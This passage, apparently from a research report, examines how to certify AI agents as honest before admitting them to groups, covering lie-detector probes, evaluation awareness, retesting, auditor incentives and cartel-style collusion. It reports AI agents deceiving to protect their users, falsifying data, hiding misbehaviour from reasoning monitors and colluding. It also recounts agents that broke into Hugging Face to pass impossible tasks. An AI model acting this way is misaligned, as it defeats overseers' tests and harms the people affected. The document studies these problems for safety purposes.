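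The two sides partly have different uses in mind. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors will be a useful part of an auditor's toolkit, from a strong hope, that they will support claims such as "this model does not believe it has that goal, with at least 95 per cent probability". They think the weak hope is plausible but the strong one is well out of reach of the methods they tested. A certificate of honesty would require the strong hope to be fulfilled. The later probes did better on most of the same models but still missed the Bird Labs goal in conversations with free users.

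Hollinsworth and colleagues make a similar distinction. They recommend using probes to monitor any risky model while it works, when a probe can read the activations behind each action. They think researchers need to better understand the different characters one model can adopt before attempting ambitious pre-release audits.

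## Would a certificate of honesty still hold after admission?

Suppose an auditor tests a travel agency's agent, finds no lies and certifies it as honest. A group that admits the agent on this evidence assumes that its test answers reflect a lasting disposition, that it will behave the same way among other agents, that it will not change by next month, and that the certificate applies to its other copies. Any of these assumptions can fail while the others hold.

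### Tests that agents recognise

An agent that can tell a test from real work could behave well only in the test. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models to tell the two apart in a collection of 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. The benchmark doesn't measure whether models make this judgment unprompted or act on it.

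Some AI models ask, unprompted, whether they are being tested. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the testing organisation Apollo Research had three days with a near-final version of the model. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being in a test in its written reasoning in 50.6 per cent of samples. It falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo concluded that such low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model so often recognised the tests and the testing period was short.

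A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has, so Anthropic looks for signs of awareness in its models' internal activity. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, an AI judge linked these signs to a substantive choice the model made, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

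The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they think they're being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another in which doing so barely affected the answers of open-weight models. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports only modest effects so far. Awareness of a test can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute saw Astra attack outside software suppliers in simulated security exercises, but couldn't tell how much of this was because Astra had worked out that the targets weren't real.

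A good test could become much less effective if defectors recognise it even some of the time. Suppose a test catches 95 per cent of defectors and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest agents. If defectors recognise the test half the time and then act exactly like honest agents, it catches only 48 per cent of them (half of 95 plus half of 1).

Tests built from real work are harder to recognise. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own employees' past coding tasks, with Astra taking over for the last turn. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 per cent of these replays, and a monitor flagged serious misconduct in 34 of them, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. An AI judge asked to pick out the real record chose Astra's replay 42.6 per cent of the time; random guessing would give 50 per cent. But building such a test requires access to private records, which cover only work that agents have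 already done.

### Honest in one situation, misleading in another

An agent's honesty may also depend on what it would lose by being honest. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) simulates a company in which four employees let their personal agents divide up the team's work. Alice and Carol are both data scientists, and one of them has to work with Bob. Both have told colleagues in confidence that they refuse to, because he has harassed them.

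Their agents can read these private messages. They have orders not to reveal or hint at anything private, and the agent chairing the discussion keeps asking for "the actual obstacle". Nobody has told them to lie. An agent that wants to keep its user from working with Bob can invent a reason, reveal the real one, or refuse to explain and leave the work unassigned unless the other agent gives in. It can also give in itself, which is honest and keeps the secret but means its user has to work with Bob.

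Seven open-weight models each played ten runs, which gave 140 agents acting for Alice or Carol. Of these, 135 tried to avoid Bob:

- 41 made false claims, such as that Alice was well prepared for the other task.
- 66 made no false claim but presented some true consideration as if it were the real reason.
- 28 didn't deceive anyone. Most of them simply declined to explain.

Only 16 of the 70 runs ended with all the work assigned, so the deception often achieved nothing. Of the 41 agents that made false claims, 20 first acknowledged in their reasoning that the claim was false, and 18 of those then reasoned their way out of the doubt. This is a problem for a lie detector, because an agent may have convinced itself of the claim by the time it writes the message.

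Taraz and colleagues also varied the instructions about confidentiality:

| Instruction | Agents that revealed the reason | Agents that didn't deceive |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 71% | 38% |
| **Don't reveal private matters** | 29% | 20% |
| **Stronger and more specific** | 1% | 21% |

An instruction that protected Alice's secret thus made deception more common. Adding an order never to lie on her behalf didn't help, since 30 of 100 agents made false claims with it and 28 without it.

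The models' ranking also depended on the situation. Eleven of 20 agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol made no deceptive statement in the main experiment, whereas every agent running on Kimi K3 deceived somebody. In another version, a colleague offered Alice's agent a meeting at the only time when Bob was free. In eight of ten runs, gpt-5.6-sol presented this movable meeting as fixed and used it as an excuse. Kimi K3 did so in at most two. (The second version had the strictest confidentiality instruction, which may explain part of the change in gpt-5.6-sol.)

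A single honesty score would hide this. It seems better to treat honesty as several tendencies, each tied to a kind of situation, and to list on the certificate the situations the auditor tested, as a driving licence lists types of vehicle. The certificate would also have to specify whom the agent is honest with, because Alice's agent misled her colleagues to protect her. Taraz and colleagues used a single scenario and don't expect their rates to carry over to others, so an auditor would need to test many.

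### Alone and in company

Most tests examine an agent by itself. Vaid found that agents that rarely cheated alone nearly always did so after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, so a certificate an agent earned alone may be a poor guide to its behavior once anyone in the group has cheated. An auditor could instead test the candidate in a team with a planted cheat.

OpenAI has started to test how agents respond to bad influences. In one test, an agent with a browsing task could reach a message board full of instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84 per cent of samples and followed the instructions in 52 per cent. Astra engaged with it in 27 per cent and never followed the instructions. Such a test covers only the influences its designers thought of.

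### What changes after the test

Further training on one subject can change an agent's behavior in unrelated areas. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained versions of a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 6,000 answers to medical questions, some of them subtly harmful. He then asked each version whether it would take resources or powers that its task didn't require. When three quarters of the medical answers were harmful, the model refused about as often as a version trained only on good advice, as long as it reasoned before answering. With reasoning switched off, it refused 30 percentage points less often. Operators do switch reasoning off to save money, so a certificate based on the default setting wouldn't describe the agent they run.

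Changes can also happen without the customer's knowledge. Kaplan cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. In another study, a model had learned to cheat during training. After developers gave it further safety training on chat questions, it did well on chat tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

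New instructions can change how honest a model is without any further training. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 follows an operator's instructions to assert something it knows to be false more often than other recent Claude models do, if it judges the harm to be low. A model may therefore be honest under one operator's instructions but not another's, even though its weights are the same.

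Memory and tools are harder to track. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that memories, search indexes and learned skills can preserve an update's influence after its source is gone. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) adds that combining several adapters (small sets of extra weights) may invalidate the assumptions under which each was tested.

Remote attestation can reveal a change in an agent's weights or standing instructions, but the agent's memory changes with every task. Including the memory in the fingerprint that attestation checks would make the certificate lapse daily, while leaving it out would let a harmful memory go undetected. The issuer has to decide which changes cancel a certificate immediately and which can wait for the next scheduled test.

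### Retesting

*Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) describes a scheme for the related problem of checking whether agents still mean the same thing by the terms they share. The system retests each term on recent examples at set intervals and revokes the term's certificate if the agents disagree too often. A similar scheme for honesty would need a test precise enough to tell a real change in honesty from chance variation.

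Kaplan measures precision by testing the same model twice, since any difference must then be noise. A test of thirty questions, each in six wordings, had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of about 3 percentage points in a model that gave the desired answer 95 per cent of the time. In models whose answers varied more, the shift had to be between 6.5 and 11 points to be detected as reliably. Precision improves with the square root of the number of questions, so detecting a one-point shift in the first model would take nine times as many, or 270.

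Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If each test has a 5 per cent chance of flagging an unchanged agent, monthly tests have a 46 per cent chance of flagging it at least once in a year. Requiring a second test to confirm each alarm cuts that to 3 per cent, but also lowers the chance of detecting a real three-point shift from 80 to 64 per cent.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends adding past failures to the tests and releasing updates to a few users first, with an automatic return to the old version if something goes wrong. These steps also delay useful updates, so the survey suggests stricter checks for agents with powerful tools than for assistants that can only read.

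### One mistake, a hundred members

An auditor can test the same AI model 10,000 times, which nobody can do with a human applicant. But if the auditor wrongly certifies the model, the group may admit a hundred defecting copies at once.

Suppose again that 10 per cent of candidates are defectors and the test catches 95 per cent of them, so that about 0.6 per cent of those who pass are defectors. If copies behave alike and the test's mistakes about different models are independent, a group of 100 faces these risks:

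| Members | Chance of any defectors | Likely number if there are any | Chance of a defector majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100 different models** | 43% | 1 | Practically none |
| **5 models, 20 copies each** | 3% | 20 | Under 1 in 500,000 |
| **1 model, 100 copies** | 0.6% | 100 | 0.6% |

The average number of defectors is a little over 0.5 in every row. A group that a single defector could ruin is safest with one model, while a group that relies on juries is safer with several. The assumption of independence in the middle row is optimistic, because models from different developers may all exploit the same weakness in a test.

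Copies of the same model don't always behave alike. In the *Trilemma* experiment, some agents running on one model deceived while others stayed honest. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards, so a certificate has to identify the whole configuration, not just the model.

### Who could issue a certificate?

The developer has the weights, the training records and the staff, but it profits when its model passes. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with some contributions from outside testers. An outside auditor has less reason to be lenient but usually has less access. Apollo had three days with Astra and could read its reasoning on only two of them. It had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's evaluation awareness with that of the older GPT-5.5.

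Full access would let auditors build probes, but developers guard their weights closely because anyone who obtained them could run the model. Auditors could work on the developer's computers and publish only their conclusions, but the group would then have to trust conclusions it couldn't check.

An auditor must also be free to withhold an assessment. Kaplan mentions an outside evaluator that did so because the model seemed to recognise the test. Withholding one is harder for an auditor whose next contract depends on the developer. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied the same conflict in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked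 some of their readings, the reports became more truthful and the factories polluted less. A platform for AI agents could copy all three measures.

Even independent auditors can't stop developers from training models to pass the test once admission depends on it. Kaplan describes an experiment in which researchers penalised a model whenever a monitor caught it misbehaving in its written reasoning. The model kept misbehaving but learned to write reasoning that looked innocent. Training on material about evaluations may also raise safety scores, even in models that never mention being tested, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*.

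Auditors can respond by keeping tests secret and writing new ones after training ends, as OpenAI did for some of Astra's tests. But a developer still learns from every failure and can keep submitting new versions until one passes, much as a defector can reapply under new names. A certificate should therefore record how many earlier versions failed.

### How large must the sanction be?

Since screening misses some defectors, a group also needs to detect and punish dishonesty after admission. Suppose that honest membership is worth 20 to an agent's operator, as in the earlier example of a member who earns 2 a round for ten rounds. A dishonest agent can also commit one fraud worth 60. The group detects the fraud with probability d, and if it does, the operator loses S. Let m be the share of defectors that screening misses and f its false positive rate.

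An operator who applies once with an honest agent can expect 20(1 − f). With a dishonest one it can expect m(20 + 60 − dS). Dishonesty is unprofitable when

dS > 80 − 20(1 − f)/m.

The sanction then has to exceed these amounts:

| Defectors caught by screening | Honest candidates rejected | 25% chance of detection | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No test** | None | 240 | 120 | 67 |
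| **35%** | 20% | 222 | 111 | 62 |
| **60%** | 1% | 122 | 61 | 34 |
| **95%** | 1% | None needed | None needed | None needed |

Alternatively, if the largest sanction the group can impose is 100, it has to detect more than 60 per cent of frauds without screening, but only about 31 per cent with the test that catches 60 per cent of defectors. With the test that catches 95 per cent, a dishonest agent earns its operator an average of 4 even if nobody detects the fraud, while an honest agent earns 19.8.

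That last result holds only if the operator applies once and can't change the agent afterwards. An operator who has an honest agent certified and then rewrites its instructions has already passed the screening, so only detection and sanctions can deter the operator. The expected sanction dS must then exceed the full 60, and the top row applies however good the test was. Retesting helps by raising the chance of detection.

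Expulsion takes away at most the 20 that continued membership is worth. If the group detects a quarter of frauds, the sanction has to total 240, so the other 220 must come from a deposit or a legal claim against the operator, which requires knowing who the operator is. Large sanctions also harm honest members when verdicts are wrong. If the group wrongly convicts one honest member in a hundred, honest members lose an average of 2.4 each, more than a tenth of what membership is worth to them.

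### Defectors that ignore sanctions

The calculation assumes that a defector weighs the gain against the loss. A saboteur may care more about damaging the group than about any deposit, and an agent with a hidden loyalty or a faulty habit may not consider the penalty. The harm from such defectors depends on how many get in and how quickly the group stops them.

If the group catches each harmful act with probability d and expels the culprit, a defector that sanctions don't deter commits 1/d harmful acts on average. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidates are defectors of this kind and d is 25 per cent. Without screening, they commit 400 harmful acts. With a test that catches 95 per cent of them, five get in and commit 20. Doubling the chance of detection cuts that to 10, but raising the sanction has no effect on these defectors. Heavy sanctions do discourage operators who weigh the consequences from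 applying, so the defectors that still apply are mostly ones that no sanction would deter.

If all 100 members are copies of one wrongly certified model, they may commit 100 harmful acts in the first round. There are no honest members to report them, so the platform or another outsider has to intervene. Once it catches one copy, it can cancel the certificate for all of them. Even if the agents ignore sanctions, their operator may respond to them. An operator who stands to lose a deposit of 220 has a reason to retest its agents after every update.

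## Can the same defences protect a group that does harm?

Reputation, punishment and verification can also protect a group that does harm, because none of them depends on whether the group benefits outsiders. In a price-fixing cartel, for example, companies that should compete agree to keep their prices high. The defector is the member that undercuts the others or tells the authorities, and the cartel can use all three defences against it.

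Boyd and Richerson (1992) gave this warning in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*. *Tit for Tattling* (2022) summarises their result as showing that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour if members also punish those who fail to punish, and so on. Suppose a rule costs each of ten members 1 and helps nobody. If the other nine each fine a rule-breaker 0.5, breaking the rule costs 4.5 and obeying it costs only 1, so everyone obeys.

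### How a cartel keeps its members loyal

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes collusion as undesired cooperation. It is easiest when a few members deal with each other repeatedly, can see what the others do, have a lot to gain and face little competition from newcomers. They also need a way to detect cheating and a credible punishment for it. Most of these conditions would help any group cooperate.

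Suppose each member of a cartel earns 10 a year more than it would under competition. A member that secretly undercuts the others earns 25 more than under competition for one year, but then the others lower their prices and nobody earns anything extra again. If the cartel has an 80 per cent chance of surviving each year, a loyal member can expect to earn an extra 10/(1 − 0.8) = 50 in total, so undercutting doesn't pay. This is direct reciprocity, and it deters undercutting here whenever the chance of survival is above 60 per cent.

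Authorities can make it harder for members to monitor each other. In a sealed-bid auction, a member can undercut the agreed price and win before the others notice. When the European Commission found container shipping companies signalling future price rises through public announcements, it made them stop the announcements.

### Making it pay to report

A leniency programme gives immunity, or a smaller fine, to the first member that reports the cartel and supplies evidence. The European Commission fined a group of truck manufacturers €2.93 billion in 2016, but MAN, which had revealed the cartel, avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion.

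Take a cartel of two, with a fine of 60 each and an investigation that has a 30 per cent chance of succeeding without a confession. If both stay silent, each has a 30 per cent chance of losing 60 and a 70 per cent chance of keeping the 50 that the cartel is worth, for an average of 17. If both report, each has an even chance of being first. With full immunity for the first, a member's payoffs are:

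| | The other stays silent | The other reports |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay silent** | 17 | −60 |
| **Report** | 0 | −30 |

Without leniency, a member that reports always loses 60, so neither member has a reason to report. With leniency, each member does better to report if it thinks the other is more than 36 per cent likely to report, and to stay silent otherwise. If the investigation had more than a 45 per cent chance of succeeding, reporting would be the better choice whatever the other did.

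Leniency therefore works partly by making members distrust each other, and mutual verification could restore that trust. Two agents that could prove to each other that neither would report, as programs do in a program equilibrium, could safely keep their 17. Retaliation can also keep members silent. If the investigation had a 60 per cent chance of succeeding, a member would average −16 by staying silent and 0 by reporting. A credible threat to make any informer lose more than 16 elsewhere would make silence the better choice.

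### Did leniency raise detection?

The effect of leniency programmes on cartels is hard to measure because nobody can count the cartels that authorities never find. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, instead modelled how the number of discovered cartels should change after a reform. The number should jump at first if detection improves, and later fall below its old level if deterrence improves. Two decades of US cases were consistent with both predictions. Steffen Brenner found no evidence that the European Union's 1996 leniency programme made collusion harder, but his data end in 2003 and so barely cover the period after an important revision in 2002.

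In laboratory experiments, where researchers can see every cartel, leniency generally leads to fewer cartels and more reports. Some experiments also find higher prices in the cartels that still form.

In a numerical model, Chen and Harrington (2005) found that full leniency always makes collusion harder, but partial leniency can make it easier than no leniency. A discount on the fine also lowers the penalty that members expect when they join. In the two-member example, if the first to report still paid half the fine, the investigation would need a 73 per cent chance of success, rather than 45 per cent, for reporting to be the best choice whatever the other member does.

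Leslie Marx, Claudio Mezzetti and Robert Marshall estimated that 80 to 90 per cent of US leniency applications came after the Justice Department had already opened an investigation. This fits the example, since a member that fears no investigation would lose 50 by reporting. Leniency probably helps authorities detect more cartels, but it seems to depend on an authority that can find cartels without leniency.

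Leniency applications fell by 58 per cent between 2015 and 2021, according to the OECD's *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (2023). Fewer cartels may have formed, or private lawsuits may have made companies afraid to confess. Later OECD figures show a 58 per cent rise in 2023 and a 20 per cent fall in 2024. The programmes still matter. All three of the UK's cartel cases in 2025 began with an application for leniency or immunity, as did two of the European Commission's three, according to A&O Shearman's *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement*.

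### Programs that learn to collude

Pricing programs can form a cartel without making any agreement. In simulations by Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020), programs learned by trial and error to charge more than the competitive price, though they couldn't communicate and nobody had told them to collude. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) notes that the programs sustained these prices by rewarding and punishing each other, and that agents based on language models also collude.

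Idowu and colleagues doubt that leniency can work on an agent with no internal concept of collusion. They describe a proposal by Banerjee that doesn't require a confession. The authority would guarantee the revenue of the first agent to cut its price if the others punish it by cutting theirs. If the guarantee is credible, agents rush to defect first and the authority never has to pay.

Another approach is to penalise high prices directly. In simulations by Chica and colleagues, a large enough penalty on any platform that charged more than the market average reduced collusion almost to zero. But in a real market, the penalty would also fall on any platform that charged more because its service costs more to provide.

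### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them posted over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack.

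Many of these agents had received tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted access to the scoring program or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or returning favours. (An agent could have several motives, and METR didn't check the classifications in detail.)

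The agents cooperated well. METR noticed no free riding, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Agents that hesitated came under pressure to honour their commitments. After a case of mistaken identity, at least 19 agents began publishing keys so others could verify who had sent a message.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this rarely stopped them. One judged the activity malicious and decided not to take part. Another vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had proposed it obeyed. Between three and six agents considered alerting people, but none did. Some thought it wasn't their job or saw no way to do it, and some raised their concerns on the group's own message board instead.

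In DeepMind's run, by contrast, 24 of 100 agents tried to stop the cheating. The Cooperative AI Foundation suggests that this difference arose partly because agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. If so, the cheating agents mostly met each other, which gave them the advantage that assortment gives cooperators.

METR's findings are limited because its investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that made up about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. They couldn't rule out that it made mistakes or misled them.

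### Supporting cooperation without supporting collusion

The Cooperative AI Foundation draws four lessons from this and other incidents:

- **A group can be unsafe even if each member looks safe.** In a 2025 espionage campaign, hackers divided the work into harmless-looking tasks for separate Claude agents, which got past Anthropic's safeguards.
- **Copies can go wrong together.** A monitor should therefore run on a different model from the agents it watches, preferably one from a different family.
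- **Groups of rogue agents may develop more ambitious goals than single agents.** The evidence is mixed, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face kept to the modest goal of passing their tests.
- **Training against one failure can cause another.** OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator made them readier to defer to other agents. But after Anthropic trained Claude on business tasks and to resist hostile agents, it formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated market. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic removed that training.

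Platform rules raise the same difficulty. To prevent collusion, Idowu and colleagues suggest changing agents' identities regularly, delaying information about what others have done, limiting communication and bringing in new agents. Each would also weaken indirect reciprocity, which depends on stable names and up-to-date records.

A platform could decide which defences to allow based on the agents' roles. Agents that build a program together need to share information and remember who did good work, but rival bidders don't need to talk to each other, and neither do an agent and its monitor. Some cases will remain unclear, because sellers that agree on a safety standard may use the same meetings to agree on prices. Idowu and colleagues think each field may need its own baseline for how honest competitors behave, so that useful coordination can be told apart from collusion.

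### Honest members and newcomers

Without such a baseline, a group can punish agents for a coincidence. Two sellers that run on the same model may set the same price because they learned from the same data. If agents know that any resemblance can be punished, they may also avoid legitimate cooperation. Rivals can also file false reports, which an overseer may struggle to check when the evidence is one agent's summary of another's behaviour.

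Strict admission rules can harm people outside the group as well as the newcomers they turn away. Until 2012, France's three mobile operators avoided offering low-cost plans. When a fourth operator, Free Mobile, entered the market, all three launched cheap brands. Deposits and entry fees are hardest for poorer applicants to pay, so established members that set them have a reason to make them higher than fraud prevention requires.

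### Threats that agents can prove

Hammond and colleagues list threats and extortion among the risks of commitment. Suppose Dirk can spend 1 unit of his money to destroy 5 of Ann's, and demands 2 to leave her alone. Ann can normally refuse, because Dirk would then only lose money by carrying out the threat. But if Dirk's agent can prove that it will carry out the threat despite the loss, Ann does better to pay 2 than to lose 5. The proof makes his threat credible in the same way it would make a promise credible.

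Ann could commit first to never paying, and Dirk would then have no reason to threaten her. But if each commits before learning of the other's commitment, she loses 5 and he loses 1. Hammond and colleagues suggest research on limiting agents' power to commit and on keeping people involved in their decisions. Both measures could also prevent useful promises. Enforcing only contracts that everybody affected has signed would be a narrower rule, but agents could still make threats elsewhere.

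### Judges, appeals and a way to report

Idowu and colleagues recommend separating the people who train or run agents from those who decide on sanctions, and rotating the overseers. Independent adjudicators have some experimental support. Independent juries resisted capture better than ordinary peer juries in DeepMind's simulations, and independently paid auditors reported pollution more truthfully in Gujarat. Neither study concerned a group whose members all profited from the harm. Such a group needs an outside adjudicator, because even an honestly chosen jury of cartel members would have a reason to protect the cartel.

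Less evidence supports appeals. Ostrom found cheap ways to settle disputes in many lasting communities, but couldn't isolate their effect. In principle, requiring a second, independent hearing to confirm a sanction would prevent most wrongful sanctions but let more guilty members go unpunished. An appeal also helps only if the group can undo the sanction. This favours starting with restricted access or a temporary exclusion, as Idowu and colleagues propose, and keeping permanent bans for serious or repeated offences.

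The evidence for protected reporting among people is stronger. A 2019 EU directive requires safe reporting channels and protection from retaliation, and Idowu and colleagues cite US experience showing that paying informants a share of the fines can substantially increase good tips. The US Justice Department, which can pay up to 30 per cent of a fine, made its first antitrust award of this kind in January 2026, according to JD Supra's *Strengthening Investigative Powers Signifies A Continued Appetite For Enforcement*. The $1 million award followed a bid-rigging case against an online platform for used-car auctions.

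The evidence for AI agents is indirect. DeepMind's whistleblowers used a reporting address that nobody monitored, and METR found agents that considered reporting but saw no way to do it. A monitored channel would be easy to provide, but it may not be enough. The agents at OpenAI that considered reporting didn't look for a channel, so developers might also have to train agents to use one.

Rewards for reporting could help, but agents might take turns colluding and reporting each other to collect them. In the two-member cartel, any reward above 17 makes reporting the best choice, and a reward of 30 per cent of the fine of 60 would be 18. If one operator secretly ran both members, it would collect 18 for the member that reported and pay 60 for the other, a net loss of 42. It would therefore lose money by staging a cartel unless the cartel had already earned it more than that.
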